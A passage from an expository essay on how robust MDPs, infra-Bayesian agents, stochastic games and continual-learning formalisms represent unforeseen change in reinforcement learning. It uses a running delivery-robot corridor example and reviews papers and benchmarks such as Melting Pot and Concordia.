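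Rectangularity rules out any unknown quantity that affects two states at once. Suppose that a longer route has two heavy doors and one porter, who spends a share *q* of his day at the first door and the rest at the second. Each door is shut when he is away from it, so the robot meets one shut door per trip on average, whatever *q* is. A rectangular set lets the adversary pick *q* separately for each door, so it includes a building in which the porter is at neither. The robot therefore prepares for two shut doors, which cannot happen. In many real changes, one cause, such as a holiday or a power cut, similarly alters many places together in a regular way.

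The problem is much harder without the condition. Grand-Clément proves that for general sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. The proof takes a well-known problem, deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point once and return to its start, and encodes it as a robust MDP in which the agent has no decisions to make.

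Rectangularity has another consequence, which matters more for an agent that will meet change. If the set is also closed and convex (convex means that it contains every mixture of its members), at least one best policy ignores the past. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability *p*, the second with probability 1 − *p*. If the set contains only *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, the agent can pick its first action by tossing a coin, see the result and choose correctly from then on. Over ten choices, leaving discounting aside, it reaches the good state 9.5 times on average, compared with 5 for an agent that tosses a coin every time. But if the set contains every value from 0 to 1, the adversary can choose *p* = 0.5, which makes both actions equally good. Making the set convex therefore removes the worst-case benefit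 of learning from past results.

Two related methods train for the worst case over disturbances instead of transition tables. One perturbs what the agent observes. For example, the robot's distance sensor might be off by up to five centimetres, and training prepares the policy for the most damaging error in that range. The other trains a second network to disturb the agent, for example by pushing its wheels with limited force, while the agent learns to cope. The second network may find combinations of pushes that no designer would have tried, but it cannot install a gate, because the designer decides which parts of the world it can affect and how strongly.

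### Sets of probabilities that an agent can update

Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning also judges a policy by its worst case, but it adds a way to learn. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions over everything that might happen, where a Bayesian agent has only one. The designer can combine two hypotheses by averaging them with weights, as a Bayesian would, or by putting both in the set without weights. Suppose she believes nine days in ten are quiet. Averaging gives the short corridor an expected reward of 6.6 for a single trip, so the robot takes it. Without weights, only the busy day's −6 counts, and the robot takes the long corridor.

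Formally, each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. The agent values a policy that earns the reward *f* at

min over members of (λ E[*f*] + *b*),

where the average E uses that member's μ. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent removes them from μ but adds to *b* the reward that its policy would have earned in them. This bookkeeping keeps later decisions consistent with the original plan. Without it, the member that is worst for the whole plan might differ from the one that is worst for what remains, and the agent could drop a sound plan halfway. If the set has a single member, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

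*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* contains two experiments that show when such an agent learns. The first is the earlier two-lever problem, with payout chances in the ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The agent's set allows the chances to change in any way from one pull to the next. Even after a hundred good results from the first lever, its chance on the next pull could be 0.3, so the agent stays with the second. At worst, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, it loses 0.3 per pull relative to the better lever. An agent that always pulled the first lever could lose 0.5 per pull. The comparison with Bayesian agents slightly favors the new method, because those agents were certain of one extreme combination of chances. The paper notes that a Bayesian who treated all permitted combinations as equally likely would also choose the second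 lever.

In the second experiment, the probabilities stay fixed for a whole run, so the agent can learn from past results. One lever pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world may also be risky, meaning that the better-paying lever occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which lever is better, but not to whether the world is risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

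| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its probability that the world is risky | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent learns which lever gives the higher reward and then pulls the other one, because in a risky world the better lever has the trap. In dangerous worlds, this strategy does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right probability and much better than one with the wrong probability. In safe worlds, it has a high regret of 39.6, which is what an agent loses by pulling the lower-reward lever 99 times.

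This is a better result for worst-case methods than the first experiment, since it shows that a set can allow learning. But the agent starts with the trap as one of its hypotheses, so the experiment tests whether it can handle a known danger of unknown probability. The equivalent robot is one whose maker has thought of the gate but doesn't know how common gates are.

The same holds for work in continuous time, where the agent adjusts its behaviour at every instant. *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (Li, Fei and Fei, 2025) studies a system subject to random noise. Only a lower and an upper limit on the noise's volatility, meaning how violently it varies, are known, and the method maximises the lowest expected reward over all the probability distributions that fit those limits. "Knightian" in the title therefore means that the outcomes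 are known but their probabilities are not. The paper is motivated by self-driving cars, which face conditions that historical data cannot fully capture, yet it sets the limits from historical data. It divides past observations into batches, measures the variance of each batch and takes the smallest and largest. The robot's maker could set her interval for *p* similarly, from the best and worst months in her log, but months without a gate would give her no information about gates.

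### New causes whose effects fall inside the set

Lehman and colleagues criticize robust methods for using numerical noise in place of new types of actor. They accept that these methods work well in closed worlds, but object that the experimenter still decides what to be robust against.

There is a good reply to part of this. A robust policy's guarantee depends on whether the true transition probabilities lie in the set, not on why they have those values. Suppose that another company's cleaning machines, which the robot's maker has never heard of, begin to use the short corridor and raise *p* from 0.2 to 0.3. The machines are a new type of actor, but if her interval runs from 0.1 to 0.35, her guarantee still holds, because they affect the robot only by obstructing it more often. A designer does not have to foresee causes if she has bounded their effects. However surprising the machines are,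 they bring only a quantitative change by the definitions used here.

It also doesn't matter whether the machines arrive before deployment or halfway through. With a rectangular set, the adversary's search for the worst table is an MDP whose actions are choices of transition probabilities. An MDP has an optimal policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, so an adversary that can change the table between steps can do no better against a robot with a fixed policy than one that must keep the same table throughout. The guarantee therefore holds however much the probabilities drift, as long as they stay inside the set at every step.

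The weakness in this reply is how people choose the set. The 95 per cent guarantee assumes that the records come from one fixed table and that the same table applies afterwards, so it covers only errors in estimating the old building's table. An interval based on old records will contain the new value of *p* only by luck or because the maker used judgment to add a margin. A longer log makes this worse in one respect, because it narrows the interval and leaves less room for the effect of the cleaning machines.

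A designer might try to cover the rest with a general allowance, letting any trip down either corridor end, with a probability of up to ε, in an unspecified disaster valued at −50. A corridor with a worst case of *x* then has a worst case of (1 − ε)*x* − 50ε. With ε at 5 per cent, the long corridor's 4 becomes 1.3 and the short corridor's 3 becomes 0.35. The deduction never changes which corridor looks better. It only makes the dock more attractive, and once ε passes about 7.4 per cent the robot stops going out. Such an allowance can help determine how much an agent should do under uncertainty, which is useful where a safe option exists.

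So Lehman and colleagues are right about the gate but too sweeping about new actors. Robust methods suit changes whose causes are unspecified but whose effects on the agent are few and measurable. A bridge designer who allows for a certain load does not need a list of everything that might cross. These methods are much weaker when a change can affect the agent in a way the model does not represent. Anyone told that an agent is robust should therefore ask which quantities may vary, by how much, and whether the range comes from old records or a deliberate margin.

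### Misjudged dangers in a world that stays the same

Lehman and colleagues also cite evidence that common treatments of risk cannot cope with black swans, which are rare events with extreme consequences. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that human misjudgment can cause such events even if the world does not change. They define a black swan as a combination of state and action that people treat as impossible, although it has a small but real probability, and whose reward is far worse than people believe.

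Their model contains a true MDP and a distorted one that represents human perception. They prove that an agent's estimates approach the values in the distorted MDP as it gains experience. Under certain conditions, the gap between those values and the true ones never falls below a positive minimum, which grows with the size and probability of the misjudged losses. More data cannot close the gap if all of it passes through the same distortion. *Position* (2025), which builds on these theorems, concludes that further training on familiar data will not help as long as the model treats the dangerous states as impossible.

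Suppose the long corridor in the robot example has always had a faulty door that traps one robot in twenty, but the maker has entered this probability as zero. She values the corridor at 4, when its true value is 1.3. An interval for *p* won't reveal the mistake. This is a serious problem for robust methods, because the person who misjudges the danger often also draws up the uncertainty set.

Lee and colleagues' paper gives weaker support to the claim about qualitative change. Its true and distorted MDPs have the same states and actions. If people fail to perceive a state, the distorted model still includes it, but with a zero probability of reaching it. The state's row in the transition table is therefore present but never used, rather than missing. Better judgment can repair this model by raising the probability, whereas the maker must think of the gate before she can add it to hers.

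Lee and colleagues also criticise worst-case methods directly, arguing that allowing for black swans enlarges the uncertainty set until the best policy avoids all risky activity. The robot that never leaves its dock is an extreme case. But they make this argument while reviewing earlier work and do not test it with an experiment. It also does not hold for every enlargement, since the robot still delivered parcels by the short corridor when the set allowed for a loss of 50 only in the long one.

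Their leading example of an unchanged world is the bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in that time, citing an official measure of its capacity to absorb losses, which stayed at 11.7 per cent. The example is less clear than they suggest. A bank survives only while others are willing to lend to it, so a change in investors' beliefs is a change in the bank's environment.

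## How stochastic games represent change

A bank's lenders watch the bank and each other, and they act on what they see. Whatever obstructs the robot's corridor may also act on what it observes. Robust reinforcement learning would treat the obstruction as a number within a range, whereas a stochastic game treats it as the choice of another player with its own actions and rewards.

Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in an article also titled *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe it, the game is always in one of a finite number of states, and each player picks an action from a finite set. The state and the players' actions together determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of the next state. With one player, the game is an MDP.

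*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought stochastic games into machine learning under their other name, Markov games. Littman objected that an MDP can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. The designer of a stochastic game does not have to predict how the other agents will behave, but she does have to specify who they are, what each can do, what happens after every combination of actions, and what each player is trying to achieve.

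### The corridor game

Suppose a cleaning machine now works in the robot's building. Before each trip, the machine picks a corridor to clean while the robot picks a route, and neither sees the other's choice. If the machine is cleaning the short corridor, it blocks the robot's way. The long corridor is wider, so the robot can squeeze past the machine there, but it loses time. The robot's rewards are as follows.

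| Robot's choice | Machine in short corridor | Machine in long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | −10 | 10 |
| Long corridor | 4 | −2 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 |

Littman studied two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Most cleaning machines do not compete this way, but assuming that they do makes the game easy to solve.

The machine can limit the robot's reward to −10 if the robot always takes the short corridor, and to −2 if it always takes the long one. A robot that has to make the same choice every time should therefore stay at its dock. It can do better by choosing randomly between the corridors. Let *x* be the probability that it takes the short one. Its expected reward is 4 − 14*x* if the machine is in the short corridor and 12*x* − 2 if the machine is in the long one. As *x* increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the lower of the two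 is highest when they are equal, at *x* = 3/13. Both are then 10/13, about 0.77.

That figure is the *value* of the game, the most the robot can guarantee itself on average. The machine can keep the robot from averaging more than this by cleaning the short corridor with probability 6/13. These two policies form an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Using the dock earns the robot less than 10/13, so its equilibrium policy never does so.

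Games with many states require the same calculation in each state. With *o* for the opponent's action, the value of state *s* is

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) [r(s, a, o) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, o) V(s′)].

This resembles the robust Bellman equation, except that the opponent picks an action from a list, whereas the adversary in the robust equation picks transition probabilities from an uncertainty set. The same method of repeated guesses works, but each round requires solving a small game like the corridor game for every state. Shapley proved that there is an equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current state. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, showed that two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions have a value even without discounting.

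The robot's guarantee holds against every possible way the machine could choose between the two corridors, including ways nobody has invented yet. If the machine's owner installed much cleverer software tomorrow, the robot would still average 10/13. But it would also average only 10/13 if the machine spent every day in the long corridor, even though the robot could then earn 10 per trip by taking the short one.

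### Fixed rules and a changing world

Suppose neither player knows about equilibria, and they take turns switching to whichever corridor would have been better against the other's last choice. Both start in the long corridor, and the robot receives −2. It moves to the short corridor and receives 10. The machine follows, and the robot receives −10. The robot returns to the long corridor and receives 4. The machine follows again, and the cycle restarts. The robot averages 0.5, which is less than its guarantee.

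The reward table stayed the same, but a robot that modelled its building as an MDP would have seen the obstruction probability *p* jump between 0 and 1. Records of an opponent's past behaviour can mislead an agent because the opponent may adapt to what the agent does.

Littman showed how much this matters in a simplified soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He compared ordinary Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of the environment, with minimax-Q, which learns the values in the equation above. With each method, he trained one player against an opponent that moved at random and another against a learner using the same method. He then froze each player and trained a new challenger to beat it.

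| Method and training opponent | Games won against random moves | Games won against a hand-built player | Games won against own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random moves | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random moves | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The Q-learner with the best results against the first two opponents won no games against its challenger. Q-learning looks for a deterministic policy, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. In theory, minimax-Q should break even with any challenger, and Littman attributed its shortfall to training that had not yet converged. An agent's record against a fixed set of opponents may be weak evidence of how it would do against one that studies it, so anyone told that an agent copes with other agents can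 ask for a test against a challenger.

The guarantee also requires two players with opposed interests. Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor, by contrast, both want to get past each other. They are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right. A robot trained in a building where everyone keeps left learns an equilibrium policy, but that policy will make it collide with other robots in a building where everyone keeps right.

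### The machine parks at the junction

The cleaning machine in the corridor game has two actions until its owner gives it a third, parking at the junction where both routes begin. The robot earns −10 for any trip it attempts while the machine is parked there.

If the machine parks there every time, the robot's old policy loses 10 on every trip, or 100 a day. The best policy is now to stay at the dock, which guarantees 0, because the machine can make the robot lose on average under any policy that sometimes leaves. Training had pushed the robot's probability of staying towards zero because staying was always worse than the equilibrium policy. A robot whose policy no longer changes will therefore keep leaving the dock.

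Both routes average exactly 0 even if the machine parks on only one trip in fourteen, cleaning the short corridor on six and the long one on seven.

The new action is a qualitative change because the robot's training game didn't include it. The robot's guarantee covered all strategies that used only the old actions, and no others. If the designer had listed parking from the start, the robot would have avoided the loss but never delivered a parcel. That would be far too cautious if the machine parked only occasionally to charge. If it did so on one trip in a hundred, the old policy would still average at least 0.66. The designer therefore needs to know something about the machine's goals as well as its abilities.

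### Strategies that the designers did not foresee

Players can also produce surprises without any new actions. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned the opposite reward. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The rules stayed the same throughout training, and agents received no direct reward for using objects.

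Play went through six stages as each team adapted to the other. At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps out of reach. After about 380 million games, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

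Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected this "box surfing". It was possible because the designers had written a rule that let an agent push itself along even when it was standing on a box.

The hiders learned to defend themselves against box surfing, which nobody had anticipated. This counts against the idea that a formal setting can prepare an agent only for what its designer has anticipated. But box surfing still lay inside the environment family, and was not a qualitative change by the definitions used here, because every state and action it needed was in the game from the start.

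Such surprises may also run out. Baker and colleagues described the space of strategies in their game as "inherently bounded" and thought the game unlikely to produce more than the six stages. They also looked for more general ability by testing whether the agents' skills carried over to five other tasks in the same kind of simulated world, such as counting objects and building to a plan. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than both comparison groups on three tasks, but not on the other two.

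### Unfamiliar players

An agent in deployment will usually meet players it did not train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival companies' cars, and the proportion may change from day to day.

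The Melting Pot test suite separates a game's physical world, called the substrate, from its players. The substrate includes the map, the objects and the rules. Developers may train agents in the substrate for as long as they like. Each test then replaces some of the players with "background" players that the agents have never encountered. The original suite had 21 substrates and about 85 such tests, with between two and sixteen players.

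Good results in training often failed to carry over to games with unfamiliar players. Some agents trained with shared rewards, so that each benefited from the others' success. In a version of the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation earns a high score only if others cooperate too, two kinds of these agents scored about as well in training as selfish agents. With unfamiliar players, they scored closer to an agent that acted at random, because they had never met a player that took advantage of them and had learned only to cooperate. But in a game where someone has to clean a river so that everyone's berries will grow, only agents trained with shared rewards did significantly better than random, so neither kind of training was better in every game.

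Leibo and colleagues also show mathematically that once the background players' policies are fixed, averaging over their actions gives a smaller game that contains only the agents under test. For instance, if the cleaning machine always picks the short corridor with the same probability, the corridor game becomes an MDP with that probability in its table. New players therefore change the rewards and transition probabilities but add no states or actions, so the change is quantitative.

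The new players are also less new to the researchers than to the agents, because a designer usually starts with an idea of how a background player should behave and then trains it to do so. For example, one background player cleans the river only when others are cleaning. Melting Pot provides good evidence of whether agents have overfitted to their training partners, but it covers only kinds of behaviour that somebody thought of or that training happened to produce.

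*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) revised and expanded the suite, which researchers still use. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests a method for working with a partner that is often out of sight. In a two-player mining game from Melting Pot, its agents did better than agents from the comparison methods when playing with three background players kept out of training. This is a narrow test of generalisation because it covers only three partners in one game.

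### Players that use language

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to agents built on language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In their 2024 contest, 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of social situation, including haggling over prices, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. The agents played in plain text, and a program called the game master determined the outcome of each action a player attempted. The final tests used new versions of the five situations and some background players that the teams had not seen.

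The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a standard comparison agent. Situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

These results are a poor guide to language models in 2026. Every team had to use Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model that was small even in 2024 and sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. Several teams also reported much higher scores during development than in the final tests, and Smith and colleagues see this drop as a possible sign of overfitting. The drop matters more here than the choice of model, because the teams knew in advance that they would face unfamiliar players and situations, and some may have overfitted anyway.

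Players who describe their actions in text are much less restricted than players who choose from a fixed list. A player could in principle propose something no designer had listed, such as parking a cart across the village gate, and the game master would have to decide what followed. But the designers had already divided strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, and they scored agents on that division. They also wrote some surprises into the game, such as unexpected pub closures in a situation where friends choose which pub to visit.

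Newer benchmarks go further in this direction. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) concerns coordination between language agents, and *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) concerns teamwork with partners an agent has not practised with. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) combines social dilemmas with "open-ended environmental dynamics", so the world can change as well as the players. Any benchmark described as open-ended raises the question of what generates its changes and whether that source can produce a state or action the designers did not build in.

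### How much novelty comes from other agents

Lehman and colleagues argue that surprises are unavoidable because much of any organism's environment consists of other organisms, and none can anticipate how all the others will adapt. They likewise describe the human world as the product of billions of creative agents. If they are right, a setting that includes other agents should be closer to an open world than one that adds noise to a single agent's environment.

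The hide-and-seek experiment supports part of this argument, since adaptation by opponents was enough to surprise the game's designers, but it does not show that other agents are the main source of novelty. Lehman and colleagues themselves list natural disasters and power cuts among the things nobody can fully anticipate, and they mention that a robot's motors wear unevenly with use. None of the experiments above compares these sources.

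A more serious difficulty is that people often adapt by adding something to the world. For example, the building's owner installed the gate in the long corridor, but the corridor game does not include her. The designer could add her as a player, but would then have to list her possible actions. If the list includes "install a gate", the gate is no longer unforeseen. If it includes only "alter the building somehow", the designer cannot specify the transition probabilities that the game requires for every action. Adding her as a player therefore does not remove the need to foresee what she might do. Some theorists have defined games whose players discover new actions as they play, but these are a different formalism.

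Designers can still reduce how much they have to foresee by describing actions in more basic terms. The cleaning machine's actions, "short corridor" and "long corridor", were whole strategies. If the designer had let it drive to any point on the floor plan, parking at the junction would have been possible from the start, and the machine might have learned to do it in training. The hide-and-seek agents could discover so much because their actions were as basic as moving, grabbing and locking. This is probably the experiment's most useful lesson for someone who has to model other agents.

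One drawback is that games with more basic actions take longer to learn. The seekers needed hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing. The discoveries also depend on the simulator. A real robot standing on a box could not push itself across the floor as the seekers did, so the hiders spent part of their training learning to defend against a move that is impossible outside the game. And even if the machine had been able to drive freely around the floor plan, it still could not have built a gate.

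## How continual learning represents change

In continual learning, also called lifelong learning, the agent keeps adjusting its policy for as long as it operates. A robot that cannot foresee a gate can therefore still learn from encountering one, and its designer may not need to list the changes it will meet. How much this helps depends on what counts as continual learning, which researchers have defined in very different ways.

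### A world in which every part can change

Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, start from the environment. Their most general problem is

M = ⟨S(t), A(t), r(t), p(t), x(t), O(t)⟩.

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, r the reward function and p the transition probabilities. O is the set of observations the agent can receive, and x determines which observation each state produces. The *t* means that each part can change over time. On the day the owner installs the gate, S(t) can gain a "trapped" state, and p(t) can gain transitions into it. Robust MDPs and stochastic games can't add such a state because their states and actions stay fixed.

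No agent can learn a world in which anything may change at any time. Khetarpal and colleagues say that arbitrary change gives an agent no consistent signal, and that a problem allowing it may be vacuous. If yesterday's trips contain no information about today's, learning gives the robot no advantage.

Researchers therefore add assumptions about how the world changes. One is Lipschitz continuity, which means that no quantity may change by more than a constant C times the time that has passed. A gate that lowers the long corridor's reward from 4 to −50 between one trip and the next breaks this limit unless C is at least 54, and a C that large rules out almost nothing in the robot's building. The gate does fit another assumption, piecewise change, in which the world stays the same for a while, changes suddenly and then stays the same again.

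Khetarpal and colleagues also classify problems by which parts change and by whether the agent's actions drive the change. Their general definition allows new states, but when they fit existing formulations into it, every formulation for which they specify the changing parts allows only transitions and rewards to change.

### Learners that never settle

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abel, Precup and colleagues start from the learner instead. Informally, they call a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. The formal definition uses a *basis*, which is a set of policies chosen by the designer. Abel and colleagues prove that one can describe any agent as switching among the policies in some basis as its experience grows. An agent is a continual learner relative to a given basis if there is no possible history after which it behaves like a single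 member of that basis forever. The problem is continual if every best agent is a continual learner relative to that basis.

Suppose the basis contains three policies: always short, always long and always dock. If the obstruction probability *p* alternates forever between 0.1 and 0.8, the best robot keeps switching between the first two policies, so the problem is continual. But a policy may depend on the whole history, so the designer could add the best robot's complete rule for changing corridors to the basis as a single policy. The robot would then make the same trips in the same building without ever switching policies, and the problem would no longer be continual. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual problem becomes non-continual under some other basis.

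They deny that this makes the definition empty. They conjecture that any definition built on ideas like "learning" and "convergence" requires an arbitrary reference point. They also argue that the basis is not arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what a designer can build. If she chooses a neural network of a certain size, each setting of its weights is one policy, and the training algorithm moves from one setting to another.

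This is a good defence for engineering purposes, because the question of whether a particular network's weights should ever stop changing has a definite answer. But we cannot infer from that answer whether the world contains anything new. Suppose *p* stays at 0.4 and the owner installs the gate once. The best policy is to use the long corridor until then and the short one afterwards. An agent following this policy eventually stops switching, so the problem is not continual even though it contains the change that nobody foresaw, whereas a problem in which *p* alternates endlessly between two familiar values is continual.

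Abel and colleagues' own experiment also involves familiar changes. Their agent moves through a grid world that contains ten hidden MDPs. All ten have the same states and actions, but they differ in their walls and rewards, and each has its own best policy. At every step, the world has a 0.001 probability of switching MDP without notifying the agent. Abel and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state. After each result, the estimate moves a fraction of the way towards what the agent has just experienced, and this fraction is called the *step size*. One version kept the step size at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero so that its estimates settled. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more on average, a result Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

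### What the robot gains by tracking

Suppose *p* switches between 0.1 and 0.8, its values on quiet and busy days, about once every thousand trips. As before, the short corridor averages 1 per trip and the long one 4, so a robot whose estimates converge will settle on the long corridor. A robot that always had the current value of *p* would average 6 per trip.

No robot can quite reach 6, because it can learn whether the short corridor is clear only by using it. A robot can earn about 5.6 per trip with a simple rule. It uses the short corridor until that corridor is obstructed three times in a row, then switches to the long one, but tests the short one on every fiftieth trip and returns to it if it is clear. Most of the shortfall comes from the tests, each of which loses an average of 10 during a busy period, and from quiet periods in which the robot has not yet found that the short corridor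 is clear again.

This robot starts with less information than the meta-learned one, which was trained on both kinds of day. Nobody has to specify in advance that *p* is 0.1 or 0.8, but the designer does have to know roughly how often the building changes. If *p* switched every ten trips, a test on every fiftieth trip would be useless.

The owner now installs the gate during a busy period. A robot with a step size of 0.1 has an estimate of 4 for the long corridor, and after its first −50 the estimate becomes

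4 + 0.1 × (−50 − 4) = −1.4.

The dock, at 0, now looks better, so the robot stays there on its next trip. By contrast, a robot that gave every past result equal weight would learn in smaller steps as its experience grew. After 10,000 ordinary trips down the long corridor, it would enter the gate 589 times before its estimate for that corridor fell below the 1 it expects from the short corridor.

The tracking robot's first response is the best evidence that continual learning can avoid the problem Lehman and colleagues raise. The designer had not listed a gate or a "trapped" state, or assigned a probability to either. The robot needed only a reward that reflected the damage and a chance to choose again.

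The robot still had to lose 50 first, and it may lose more. The agents in the grid-world experiment take a random action 15 per cent of the time so that they can notice changes. If a robot with three actions did the same, it would pick the long corridor at random on one trip in twenty and lose 50 each time while the gate was there. It could explore less, but it would then take longer to discover that the owner had removed the gate.

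The calculation also assumes that a technician frees the robot. If the gate destroyed the robot, the step size would make no difference, because there would be no next trip. Tracking suits changes whose first effects the agent can survive and that last long enough for what it learns to be useful.

### Limits on the total amount of change

For simpler problems, researchers can calculate how much reward an agent must lose in a changing world. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, consider an agent that chooses among K levers for T steps, with every reward between 0 and 1. The levers' average rewards may change any number of times, gradually or in jumps, but the total change cannot exceed a *variation budget* V. This total is the largest change in any lever's average at each step, summed over all steps.

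The environment family is the set of all reward sequences within the budget. As in robust reinforcement learning, the agent has to do well against the worst member. But it can learn as it goes, and its regret is measured against someone who pulls the best lever at every step. Besbes and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows roughly as

(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The reason is easiest to see with K fixed. Suppose the T steps are divided into blocks of length Δ, and in each block one randomly chosen lever is slightly better than the others. If its advantage is about 1/√Δ, the agent cannot reliably find it before the block ends, so the agent loses about √Δ per block, or T/√Δ over all T/Δ blocks. Shorter blocks increase this total loss, but each new block uses about 1/√Δ of the budget V. The shortest blocks the budget allows have length (T/V)^(2/3), and substituting this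 length into T/√Δ gives a loss of V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The policy that comes close to this limit runs a standard learning method for a fixed number of steps, then discards everything it has learned and starts again. More steps between restarts make its estimates less noisy but more likely to be out of date. The table gives the results for two levers and a million steps, ignoring constant factors in the regret.

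| Variation budget V | Regret per step | Steps between restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | about 11,150 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | about 112 |
| 500,000 | 1 | 2 |

The last budget is the largest the theorem allows for two levers, and a regret of 1 per step is the worst possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. More generally, if the budget grows in proportion to the number of steps, the regret per step never shrinks. This quantifies Khetarpal and colleagues' warning about arbitrary change.

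In simulations with two levers and a budget of 3, regret grew as about the 0.70 power of T, close to the predicted 0.67. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) later showed that an agent can also achieve the best rate of growth without restarting, either by using only its most recent results or by giving older results steadily less weight.

A variation budget can cover the gate even if the designer never thought of it, because a bound on the effects is enough, as it was for the cleaning machines that a robust policy could tolerate. If the designer allows for rewards from −50 to 10 and rescales them to run from 0 to 1, the gate uses 54/60, or 0.9 units, of the budget. The thousand or so switches of *p* in a million trips use about 233 units, so the gate adds less than half a per cent.

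The guarantee is weak, though. For the robot's three actions, the formula gives a regret of about 5.3 per trip in the original units, again ignoring constants. Before the gate, always taking the long corridor lost only 2 per trip compared with perfect tracking. The formula's figure is high partly because the reward range has to include −50. The formula is more useful for seeing how losses grow with the amount of change than for predicting a particular robot's reward.

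The model also requires a fixed number of levers and known limits on the rewards, and the restarting policy needs V as an input. If the owner opened a third corridor, the robot would have no lever for it. Because every lever is available again at the next step, the model includes no loss that ends the agent's life.

### Worlds too big to learn once

An agent may have to keep learning even if the world's rules never change. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes from their 2024 paper, is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. According to a summary by Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, Javed said in an earlier talk that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data, and concluded that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation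 are a promising approach.

Suppose a fixed ten-year timetable determines when the short corridor in the robot's building is busy. A robot that could store the whole timetable would never need to adapt, but one that can remember only its last hundred trips has to keep relearning whether the corridor is busy, and to that robot the building seems to keep changing.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a general reason why an agent might be in this position. An agent that is part of its environment must be smaller than the environment and so cannot hold a detailed, accurate model of it. This is a problem for Bayesian reasoning, because the agent cannot store even one correct hypothesis about its world.

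Whether bigger agents learn better depends on how fast their memory grows relative to the complexity of the problem. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a mathematical study of decision-makers with limited memory, shows that learning approaches the Bayesian ideal if memory grows faster than complexity. If complexity grows at least as fast as memory, learning can get worse even as memory increases.

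*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more optimistic Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that networks will converge on similar representations of the world as they grow. If networks converge on the real process behind their data, an agent with sufficiently broad training should work in the real world without further learning. Even then, a perfect model of the building today would not include the gate that the owner will install next month. The agent would also have to model the owner well enough to predict that she will install it.

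### An agent inside its environment

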